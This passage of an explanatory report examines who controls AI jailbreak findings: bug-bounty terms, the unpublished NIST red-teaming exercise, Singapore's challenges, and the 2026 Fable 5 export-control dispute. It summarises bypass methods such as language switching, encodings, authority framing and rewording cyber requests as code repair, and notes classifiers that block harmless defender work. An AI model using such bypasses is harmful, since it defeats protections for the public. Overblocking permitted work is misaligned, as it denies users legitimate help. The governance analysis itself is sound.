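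tl;dr sec's *Hugging Face Technical Report, AWSHound, OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10*, a security newsletter that summarised Margolis' article in August 2026, was less surprised. Its editor thought it would be "illogical" for bounty platforms not to build agents with the data they have, because rivals with automated tools might otherwise put them out of business. This doesn't show that HackerOne broke its word. But it does explain why researchers would want the promise in a contract, where a change of strategy couldn't quietly undo it.

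In April 2026, HackerOne repeated that it does not train or fine-tune large language models on confidential researcher data, but added that its AI does read researchers' submissions as context for particular tasks (Singh and Prins, 2026, *Responsible AI at HackerOne*). Training on a report changes the model, which could affect everything it does afterwards. The model stays the same when it only reads a report, for instance to check for duplicates. HackerOne says its AI suppliers, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, don't keep the data once the task is finished.

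The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* found a further limit in the company's technical documentation. Agents that attack a client's systems can't see old reports unless a user supplies one, for example to check that a fix worked. HackerOne says its testing methods come from expert-written frameworks and partly from its experience with researchers, not from reusing confidential reports.

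Even if all of this is accurate, it only partly answers the researchers' concern about competition. An expert who has read thousands of reports can write down the methods that work, and an agent can follow them without being trained on the reports, which copyright wouldn't prevent. The same could happen with jailbreaks, since HackerOne already sells automated prompt injection tests for clients' AI systems.

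### How HackerOne changed its terms

HackerOne seems to have promised new terms during the dispute. According to a Register headline reproduced by Blizine (2026), the company was "updating" its terms after bug hunters asked about AI training. The versions dated May 11 treat clients and researchers very differently.

In its *Customer Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms and Conditions* (2026), HackerOne promises clients that it won't use their input to train generative AI without consent. The promise has an exception for other kinds of machine learning, which would include programs that sort reports or predict which are valid. Singh and Prins mention no such exception in their list of safeguards, where they say that confidential data doesn't improve "our models" at all.

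Researchers had raised the objection, but their terms contain no equivalent promise. The clause on AI says only that HackerOne may use AI in parts of the platform, and refers researchers to the company's documentation. The licence they grant also became broader. This isn't evidence that HackerOne trains on their reports, since companies often ask for more rights than they plan to use, but a promise in a blog post is easier to change than one in a contract.

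Researchers may get some protection through HackerOne's clients. Once an AI tool processes a report on a client's behalf, the report arguably counts as the client's input, and HackerOne would then need the client's consent before training generative AI on it. But the client has no particular reason to ask the researcher before consenting.

A researcher who suspected a breach would also have trouble doing anything about it. The 2024 general terms send disputes to Delaware courts, rule out class actions and limit HackerOne's total liability to a researcher to $1,000. A single good bug might earn that much, so few people would sue over it. In a dispute with a client, the researcher has to cooperate with HackerOne's internal mediation team before trying any other remedy.

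Researchers can then only publicize their complaints or take future reports elsewhere. Publicity got Sprague to make a clear public statement, which private complaints probably wouldn't have done. Threatening to leave may be less effective, because HackerOne receives so many reports. It received 46,947 in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, according to figures The CyberSec Guru cites. But only about a quarter were valid, so the company still needs most of the researchers who send good ones.

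### Mozilla's 0DIN and the hosts compared

Mozilla's 0DIN pays researchers for jailbreaks of other companies' models and is more open than HackerOne about what it collects. A researcher whose jailbreak appears in its weekly dataset can't object if a security company trains a filter on the entry, as long as the company gives credit. In exchange, everyone gets the same access, including the researcher, other vendors and 0DIN's competitors.

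Most entries leave out the prompts, which would be more useful than a summary for testing a model or training a filter. This arrangement is therefore better for researchers who mainly want credit than for those who, like Pliny, want the public to have the actual attacks.

The table compares the hosts' terms. The Gray Swan row covers the 2025 contest, and the HackerOne row covers the terms in force since May 2026.

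| Host | Who owns submissions | Who may reuse them | What becomes public | What the tester receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | The tester by default, unless the entry terms say otherwise | Gray Swan and the co-sponsoring labs | A ranking with 15 of 22 models named, an analysis and some example attacks | A share of $171,800 for the 161 winners, and a place on the leaderboard |
| Kaggle, for OpenAI | The tester by default, subject to the competition's rules | OpenAI, and the public once it releases the dataset | A report and a dataset of validated findings, as OpenAI promised | A share of $500,000 for the winners |
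| HackerOne | HackerOne claims no ownership | HackerOne for its business purposes, and the client in connection with HackerOne's services | Whatever the client's policy allows | A bounty, if the client's policy offers one and the report qualifies |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Depends on the submission terms | Anyone who gives credit, for the published entries | Summaries of most published flaws and full prompts for a few | A bounty for accepted jailbreaks, and credit in the dataset |

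## The unpublished US government exercise of 2024

Governments also organise red teaming, and officials then decide what the public sees. In October 2024, testers at a security conference near Washington found 139 ways around the safeguards of several AI products. The exercise was part of a programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The testers wrote up their results, but the government never published the report.

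### Volunteers on both sides

The programme, called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), was meant to develop better ways of testing AI systems. Humane Intelligence, which had helped organise the first DEF CON event, recruited the testers. Anyone in the US could enter an online qualifying round, according to Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024).

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the round attracted 457 people, who tried to make AI systems give harmful food advice, invent travel information or give away the plots of TV series. NIST used spoilers as a harmless substitute for private or dangerous information.

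High scorers then went to the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) in Arlington, Virginia, from October 24 to 26. Kennedy and colleagues say the organisers chose the team from the top 30. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises an August 2025 Wired article, reports that about 40 researchers took part over two days. The 40 may include people who joined another way.

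Humane Intelligence also invited companies to lend it office software for testing. Companies had to apply, and the organisers assessed each application. Four took part, and The Decoder lists four targets:

- Llama, Meta's openly available language model
- Anote, a platform for building AI models
- Synthesia's generator of video avatars
- a security system from Robust Intelligence, which is now part of Cisco.

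Company representatives attended the exercise. In *Red Teaming 2*, a post on a Williams College website, one tester describes meeting engineers from Meta and Microsoft and officials from NIST, the White House science office and the federal cybersecurity agency. The suppliers could therefore learn about many of the flaws during the exercise, while other companies and the public had to wait for the report.

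NIST depends on companies to volunteer their systems. NIST (2024) explained in its ARIA FAQ that it doesn't choose which systems to test and tests only those their owners submit. A company that expects to be embarrassed can decline to take part, which gives NIST a reason to treat its volunteers gently.

### What the testers found

The exercise aimed to find weaknesses in the products and to test whether NIST's AI 600-1 was useful as a guide for red teaming. That document lists the risks of generative AI and suggests responses. Two teams of testers tried to produce failures in six categories of risk, then assessed how well the categories had worked.

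According to The Decoder, the red teamers got Llama to share information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu. They got other systems to reveal personal data or give guidance on cyberattacks. It's hard to tell from these few examples how serious the 139 methods were, or how many were variations on the same trick.

The testers also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use. This criticism is probably the safest part of the report to publish, because it wouldn't help anyone attack a model. It would have been useful to companies that rely on the same NIST document for their own tests.

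### Why the report didn't appear

The people who have written openly about the exercise say little about why its report wasn't published. In *unofficial publication*, the Williams blogger writes that the report "was never published", notes that this was in January 2025, and tells readers to "draw your own conclusions". Donald Trump returned to the presidency that month. Kennedy and colleagues don't discuss the unpublished report.

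According to The Decoder, several people who spoke to Wired anonymously said the findings were held back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If so, officials may have acted without anyone in the new administration asking them to.

An anonymous participant suspected that the resistance was to topics related to diversity, equity and inclusion. This is plausible, since the administration's AI action plan of July 2025 called for removing that subject, along with misinformation and climate change, from NIST's risk framework. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. But the action plan also called for the kind of red teaming the testers had just done, so the new administration wasn't against such exercises in general.

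A former NIST staff member told Wired that publishing similar studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. That suggests the change of president wasn't the only obstacle. NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment.

NIST did publish other work from ARIA under Trump. In November 2025, it released a report on the programme's pilot (NIST, 2025). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues say the pilot tested seven applications from five organisations. The report includes the instructions to red teamers and sample scores for three applications, labelled A, B and C. The pilot covered TV spoilers, meals and travel, which are unlikely to offend a politician or a supplier. The CAMLIS report dealt with terrorism, disinformation and well-known products, so the release of the pilot report doesn't show which of these was the problem.

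### What came out anyway

Most of what the public knows comes from Wired's article, which revealed the number of methods, the products, some of the successful attacks and the criticism of NIST's categories. The Williams blogger welcomed the article in a post, and the title *unofficial publication* seems to refer to the article rather than to a copy of the report. The blogger also says that "we wrote" the report and that it documented the exploits the testers had used.

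Humane Intelligence's account followed in October 2025, when Kennedy and colleagues presented their paper at a workshop of the same conference. They explain how the organisers chose the testers and what tasks they set, but don't give any results or name the products. They promised to discuss the "scientifically significant results" in the presentation, so attendees may have learned more.

The paper identifies the agency that commissioned the CAMLIS exercise only as "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although it thanks colleagues at NIST and press reports had already named the agency. One of its authors, Reva Schwartz, had been a lead investigator on ARIA at NIST and had since moved to a private company. The partner may have been a different agency, or the authors may have promised not to name it.

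The full list of 139 methods, the transcripts and the detailed assessment of AI 600-1 apparently remain unpublished. In June 2026 NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* page listed no report on CAMLIS, but this is weak evidence by itself because the list also left out the pilot report, which NIST had already released.

### What participants had agreed to

Companies that joined the ARIA pilot signed NIST's *ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) Data Transfer Agreement*, which gives NIST most of the control. NIST may publish the anonymised conversations, the assessors' scores and its own analysis "at NIST's discretion". A company may release its own system's outputs once the research ends, but not the testers' prompts. The company can withdraw with 30 days' notice, but NIST may keep using the outputs it has already collected.

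The agreement allows NIST to publish results but does not require it to. NIST had made a firmer statement to the public, that "evaluation results are made publicly available", with suppliers' names removed if the suppliers wished. It said it would decide the level of detail for each evaluation in advance. Someone who read this before signing up could reasonably have expected at least an anonymised report.

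The pilot agreement covers only text-based systems built for the three pilot scenarios, so it would exclude a video avatar generator. The companies at CAMLIS must therefore have signed a different agreement or an amended version of this one. The terms they signed don't appear to be public.

Even less is known about what terms the testers accepted. NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation*, a set of slides for the pilot, explains the tasks and suggests strategies, but doesn't cover who owns the prompts or who may publish them. The sign-up terms may have covered this. In a separate programme called GenAI, NIST explicitly forbids participants to publicise any data it supplies.

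The Williams blogger posted about the tests while the online round was still running, remarking in *Red Teaming* how easy it was to get a model to reveal its "secret identity". Testers therefore seem to have been free to discuss the exercise in general terms, but that does not mean they had permission to publish 139 working attacks.

### Whether the authors could publish it themselves

Copyright probably wouldn't stop the testers or Humane Intelligence from publishing. They would normally own the parts they had written, unless they had signed the rights away, and under US law one author of a joint work can usually publish it without the others' consent.

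A contract could still prevent the authors from publishing the report. An agency that commissions a report can require its approval before release, and the suppliers may have lent their products only on condition of confidentiality. The authors would need to check both agreements, and Humane Intelligence would also have to consider whether it wanted more government work.

If the contracts allowed it, the authors could start by publishing the assessment of NIST's risk categories and a summary of each type of failure. They could send the working prompts privately to the suppliers and to other companies whose models had the same weakness.

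### Singapore publishes its results

Humane Intelligence helped with a similar exercise in Singapore in late 2024, and its report came out within months. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that regulates and promotes the digital economy, organised the exercise. More than 350 participants in nine countries tested four language models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). The University of Tokyo (2024) dates the in-person event to November 3 to 5, and online testing continued into December.

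IMDA released the results on February 11, 2025, to urge developers to fix their models, according to a Straits Times article on Magzter. Before the tests, participants helped IMDA list the three main concerns about bias in each country, and they later gave feedback on the analysis of answers in regional languages. The CAMLIS testers, by contrast, had to work with existing risk categories.

IMDA ran a second challenge from January 19 to 21, 2026, with more than 80 testers from 14 countries. This time they tried to extract hidden text from simulated apps. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (IMDA, 2026) reports three initial observations: simple prompts could make apps leak data, the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and apps performed inconsistently across languages. IMDA said it was still analysing the data and would publish a full report later in the year.

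The full report appeared in June. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) prints several successful prompts with the apps' replies, suggests defences for developers and credits the testers by name. It also gives the success rates for four kinds of attack.

| Kind of attack | Success rate in English | Average success rate in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting differences in how well the app understands each language | 48.15% | 58.90% |
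| Using unusual spellings, encodings or character sequences | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Using politeness, authority or local customs | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Disguising the request as a technical or other legitimate task | 46.28% | 47.25% |

IMDA concludes that apps in regional languages were more vulnerable to most kinds of attack. The figures support this well for the first two kinds, but the fourth shows a difference of less than one percentage point, and attacks based on social customs worked better in English. Readers can check IMDA's conclusion because it published the numbers, whereas nobody outside the CAMLIS exercise can check that exercise's total of 139.

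Publication also exposed an inconsistency in IMDA's best example. In its initial observations, a tester needed 58 techniques to get an app's secret in English but only one in Khmer, and the successful English prompt was much more elaborate. The June report seems to describe the same test, but there the tester needed 58 attempts in English despite using the same simple question in both languages. If the prompts differed between the languages, the comparison is weaker evidence about the languages themselves. The transcripts would show which version is right, but IMDA doesn't appear to have released the full set.

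The June report also doesn't compare the two models behind the apps, though it names them. A government that publishes its findings can still leave out a comparison that might embarrass a partner. One model was Google's Gemma, and the other came from AI Singapore, a government-backed programme that also nominated some of the testers.

Singapore had an easier task in some respects. The testers in 2026 were looking for made-up secrets, so a successful transcript contained nothing dangerous. Google and AI Singapore had also already released their models for download. IMDA had publicly promised a report on each challenge, so publishing nothing would have been awkward, whereas NIST had only its general policy of making results public.

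Testers at CAMLIS got past Llama's safeguards by switching languages, which is close to the weakness that Singapore's IMDA described in June 2026. Withholding the American report deprived developers of an earlier warning about particular products, though it didn't keep this kind of attack secret.

### Confidential testing for the labs

NIST's newer work with the largest AI companies is deliberately private. In March 2026, NIST described its AI centre CAISI's agreements with frontier labs (NIST, 2026). The labs give CAISI access to models before and after release and waive their terms of service so that it can jailbreak the models. CAISI shares the results confidentially to help improve the safeguards.

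This resembles the bargain in a jailbreak bounty. CAISI can probably learn more this way than from a public contest, because it can test a model before anyone else can attack it, and a lab might refuse that access if it expected the results to be published. But when the results stay private, the public has to trust that the lab fixed what CAISI found.

CAISI has published some of its work, including its analysis of the later Gray Swan contest, and one of its stated goals is to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models "as appropriate". The developers of those models may have no agreement with CAISI to keep the results confidential.

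## Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 and the dispute over who should act on it

CAISI's confidential agreements rely on a lab and the government working through a finding together, but in June 2026 Anthropic and the government disagreed over one. Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, and researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about it on June 11. The next day the Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and users regained access on July 1.

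According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model that finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. The Amazon researchers bypassed these classifiers by asking Fable 5 to repair flawed code, which led it to identify flaws it had refused to look for when asked.

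### How the finding reached the government

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) says that Amazon "promptly notified" Anthropic but doesn't give a date. On June 15, *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that it was still unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it had first contacted Anthropic. Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to the White House, so Anthropic probably had very little time to respond before the government heard about the bypass.

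Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy raised the matter almost by accident, on a call with White House officials scheduled for another purpose. The officials suggested that he speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model, including those from other labs. But *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering the administration's request for feedback. Amazon would say only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

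That evening Amazon gave officials a report on the bypass, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies, which Axios doesn't name, also called officials that evening or the next morning. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes reports that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken the model. Those companies don't appear to have published any findings of their own.

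At 1 pm Washington time on June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had three calls with senior officials that day. The export control letter arrived at 5:21 pm. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. A script set up by Willison (2026), a software developer, detected that Fable 5 stopped answering at 9:59 pm.

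### Who held the report

Five parties are known to have had the report, or at least its findings, within about four days of the launch.

| Holder | When | Where it came from | What the holder did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Between June 9 and 11 | Its own researchers | Told Anthropic and the White House |
| Anthropic | By June 12 | Probably Amazon | Tried the same tasks on other models and consulted an outside expert |
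| The White House and Treasury | June 11 | Amazon | Asked for the view of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| The NSA | By June 12 | The administration | Reviewed the findings, after which officials felt they had "proof" |
| Katie Moussouris, the outside expert | By about June 13 | Anthropic | Described the report in public and criticised the controls |

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, posted on June 12, Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. The company also said it had reviewed a report "that we believe is the basis of the government's directive". In the version of the statement that Willison copied that evening, Anthropic said only that it had reviewed "the report". The more cautious "we believe" wording suggests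 that Anthropic wasn't certain it had the same document as the government. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic went through the report and the evidence with officials and Amazon.

The terms on which Amazon tested Fable 5 aren't public. Anthropic's ordinary terms forbid jailbreaking without authorisation, but Amazon may well have had permission, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, sold access to its models and belonged to Project Glasswing. Such permission often comes with a duty of confidentiality. If Amazon had accepted a confidentiality clause like the one in Anthropic's commercial terms, and if the clause covered the finding, it could have disclosed the bypass to officials only where the law required it. A voluntary phone call might then have been a breach, though Anthropic doesn't seem to have accused Amazon of one.

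It's also unclear whether Anthropic needed Amazon's permission to show the report to Moussouris. Amazon presumably owned the copyright, as the researchers' employer. Moussouris runs Luta Security, which advises organisations on handling vulnerabilities, and she helped write the international standards for disclosing them. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says Anthropic shared the report with her privately and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic, which Willison quotes, that Anthropic wasn't paying her.

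Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. Neither Amazon nor the government appears to have published it, so the public learned its contents mainly from Anthropic and from Moussouris, whom Anthropic had chosen as a reviewer. Her expertise makes her account worth taking seriously, but other experts couldn't check it against the paper.

### Whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw

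David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science council, gave the administration's side in a post on June 13. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," he added, in a passage the Miami Herald quotes. He accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety, although it had wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces part of the post. Sacks's account of the calls is second-hand, since he begins by saying that he had spoken to people inside and outside government and was setting out what he believed to be true.

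A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Another source, familiar with the administration's thinking, said Anthropic's initial position was that there was no real issue and it would do nothing. Cai and Haslett report that Amodei defended the safeguards on the calls and argued that a specific bypass was much less dangerous than a broad jailbreak.

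Both sides may be describing the same conversation. Amodei evidently didn't agree to take Fable 5 down that afternoon, and he disputed that the problem was urgent. An official could fairly call that a refusal. But Anthropic had only 90 minutes, and the fix the government eventually accepted took more than two weeks, so withdrawing the model was the only way to meet the deadline. Amodei's answer on June 12 is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic would have repaired the flaw with more time.

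The two sides also disagreed about what had happened before the launch. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. A source close to the company made a weaker claim to Axios, saying that Anthropic had notified the government several times and nobody had objected. An administration official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic had acknowledged that possibility at the launch, because it doubts that any vendor can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

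Amazon's finding may not have been the only reason for the controls. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan mention a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic and questioned whether the concern was really about security. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon over a separate dispute, but Sacks denied that this had influenced the decision.

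### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic's main defence, in its June 30 account, was that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had identified the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce that code.

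The June 12 statement described only a small number of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and didn't mention that code. Moussouris's account is slightly different. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, then turned the model's output into scripts for testing the repairs. A script that tests a repair may have to trigger the flaw first, so Moussouris and Anthropic could be describing the same code in different ways.

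Moussouris went further than Anthropic and said that this wasn't a bypass. Defending software involves finding flaws, fixing them and checking that the fixes work, so in her view Fable 5 had done what a good model should do. She is probably right that this was ordinary defensive work, but Fable 5 had refused the direct request and accepted the reworded one, so the researchers did get past a restriction. Anthropic says that it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that the bypass got past only that margin.

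About 100 security professionals signed an open letter making a similar argument, though Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't yet read the paper. The letter pointed out that AI models had been finding bugs and writing working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year".

Anthropic itself described the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed as relatively simple, so weaker models' success with them doesn't show what Fable 5 would do if someone made the same request about code whose flaws only Mythos can find. This was probably the government's real concern. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Testing that claim properly would mean using the technique on much harder code. The government ran its own tests, according to Axios'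 *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), but it doesn't appear to have released the results.

Consulting Moussouris may have made the dispute harder to settle. An unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that officials saw the expert Anthropic had enlisted as a "radical Democrat", and that this made the dispute worse. Axios doesn't name the expert, but Kahn identifies her as Moussouris. Kahn also suggests that her involvement might have triggered the controls. Axios's report doesn't support that suggestion, because it says the irritation came after the models had gone offline.

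### Pliny's separate claim

Pliny the Liberator, who had refused to compete for Anthropic's prize money in 2025 unless the data was open, also claimed to have broken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that Pliny's posts showed no real jailbreak. *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, in Daily Security Review, appears to cover the same dispute and reports that neither the technique nor Anthropic's objections were fully public.

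Daily Security Review attributes such arguments to differing definitions. Vendors tend to count only a complete and reliable bypass of all the safety filters as a jailbreak, while researchers count any method that gets a model to produce output its makers meant to restrict. However, Anthropic's June 30 post defines jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards and includes a category of minor ones. Under that definition, Anthropic could have accepted a partial bypass as a jailbreak and argued about how much it mattered. Without the details, it is impossible to judge whether Pliny's posts showed even a partial bypass.

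The officials who explained the export controls cited Amazon's report, not Pliny's posts. Amazon's private warning led to the suspension of both models in little more than a day, while Pliny's public claim seems to have produced only a disagreement with Anthropic.

### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington over the weekend of June 13. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning further changes. CAISI and the NSA decided the changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic had to make more. On June 26, officials allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, four days before lifting the controls.

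The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it measured. The figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles a new way of making the same request.

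Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If the 99% figure is right, she was too pessimistic about the fix. Anthropic concedes that it weakened the model for defenders, since the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. After Fable 5 came back, Moussouris complained that "trigger-happy guardrails" stop defenders from doing their work.

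When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. For the examples in Amazon's report, the fix may therefore do little more than change which model answers. It would matter much more for difficult code, where Fable 5 might find flaws that Opus 4.8 can't.

Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This seems at odds with the official's account that CAISI had rejected the first changes, although CAISI may have thought the safeguards strong overall and still wanted Anthropic to close this gap. In an independent test in July, the research organisation FAR.AI tried to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable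 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while FAR.AI got past those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. The test came after the new classifier, so it doesn't show whether the safeguards were good enough on June 12.

### What Anthropic promised to share

Anthropic made several commitments to the government alongside the new classifier. Some expanded work that it was already doing. Those that affect findings are:

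- It will give designated officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will notify "appropriate government counterparts" quickly when someone identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse.
- It will share the safeguards it builds in response, so that the government can test them independently.
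- It will show officials its reports on malicious use before it publishes them.
- It will take part in a federal clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities.

The White House launched a clearinghouse in July to validate findings and decide which flaws need fixing first, according to Moussouris. This is probably the one Anthropic agreed to join. It handles flaws in software such as open-source code, and it isn't clear whether it will also handle jailbreaks.

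A tester who reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic can now expect the government to learn of it. The commitments don't require Anthropic to tell the tester that it has shared the finding or to give the government the tester's name, and they include nothing about warning other vendors. Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant enough to share, though others can take a finding directly to officials, as Amazon did.

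### Telling the government before the public

There are good reasons to give a dangerous finding to a government. The vendor may respond slowly or underestimate the problem, and publishing the finding would give attackers the method. An agency such as the NSA can test the finding in private and has expertise that most vendors lack. If Amazon had discovered a universal jailbreak that unlocked all of Mythos' abilities, calling the Treasury would have been much safer than describing the jailbreak in a blog post.

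Amazon's call left Anthropic at most two days to make a fix, whereas Anthropic normally gives other companies 30 days to fix serious flaws before it publishes them. Amazon didn't publish anything, but the consequences for Anthropic were far worse than those of most published bugs.

Officials also had to use export controls, which Congress hadn't written for this situation. The controls couldn't directly force Anthropic to make a repair, so the government restricted who could use the models until the company did. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because the powers it relied on were never meant for publicly accessible AI systems.

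A company that reports a rival's flaw may have its own reasons. Sabotage seems unlikely in Amazon's case because it had invested heavily in Anthropic and stood to lose from the suspension, though Amazon also develops its own AI models. The public can't assess the motives of the other companies that called because it doesn't know who they were.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that labs might become less open with the government (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). His fear is reasonable, because a vendor that learns of a minor bypass now knows that officials might treat it as grounds for a recall. The vendor may keep the finding to itself or be slower to authorise outside testing. Anthropic's promise to notify officials reduces the problem for one company, but the others made no such promise as part of this settlement.

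By early July, the effects had reached at least one other lab, OpenAI. Axios reported that GPT-5.6 was on hold while OpenAI had daily technical discussions with officials. Its sources said the government still needed a clear process with timelines. Anthropic also asked for rules that would apply equally to all frontier developers. On the night of the suspension, it had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

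### Scoring an invented jailbreak

The dispute had shown that officials and vendors had no common way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. In a follow-up to its announcement, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

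The rater scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores. Suppose a tester adapts the story trick from the detective-novel session. In the new scene, the retired inspector looks over a hotel's booking software, and Fable 5 continues the story by listing the software's security flaws. The scene works on the first attempt and for many kinds of flaw, and the tester has posted it on a public forum. Free scanning tools can already find every flaw on the list.

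Anthropic looks at the hotel software and gives the scores in the third column. The tester then tries the same scene on newer software, and Fable 5 finds a serious flaw that no other available model can find. The tester's scores are in the last column.

| Criterion | What it measures | Anthropic's score | Tester's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero | High |
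| Breadth | How many different tasks or targets the technique works on | High | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into an attack | High | High |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Highest possible | Highest possible |
| Result | The overall level | CJS-0 | Probably one of the top levels |

Anthropic gave the jailbreak a zero for capability gain, and the draft treats any jailbreak with that score as informational, no matter how widely it works or how many people know about it. This rule is sensible for a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new, but it also means that changing one disputed score can move a finding from the bottom of the scale almost to the top.

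The score depends on which other tools the rater uses for comparison, and it can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell that month would have counted as serious because no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would now be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

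If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, Amazon's finding would probably have scored CJS-0 as well. An official who thought the technique could also expose flaws that only Mythos can find would have rated it far higher. The scale would have made clear that they needed to test the technique on harder code, though it wouldn't have ended their disagreement.

The discoverability score gives testers an incentive to publish jailbreaks. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on this criterion, while one that is already public gets the maximum score. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but Anthropic intends to use the scale to decide how urgently to respond, so a tester who keeps a jailbreak confidential may get a slower response than one who posts it online. A vendor could avoid this by setting a repair deadline that doesn't depend on the discoverability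 score.

### Who decides when vendor and finder disagree

The draft doesn't name an arbiter. The final level can't be lower than the one the four scores produce, though a rater may raise it, for instance when no repair is possible soon. This rule stops a vendor from lowering a finding's level after scoring it. It doesn't help the tester in the hotel example, because the vendor can score capability gain as zero to begin with.

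In practice Anthropic will usually decide, because it reviews the jailbreaks that people submit. Officials can overrule it if they have the evidence and are willing to use their powers, as they did in June. Few testers can call the Treasury Secretary, so most would have to publish their evidence to pressure Anthropic, which they couldn't do if they had signed an agreement forbidding publication.

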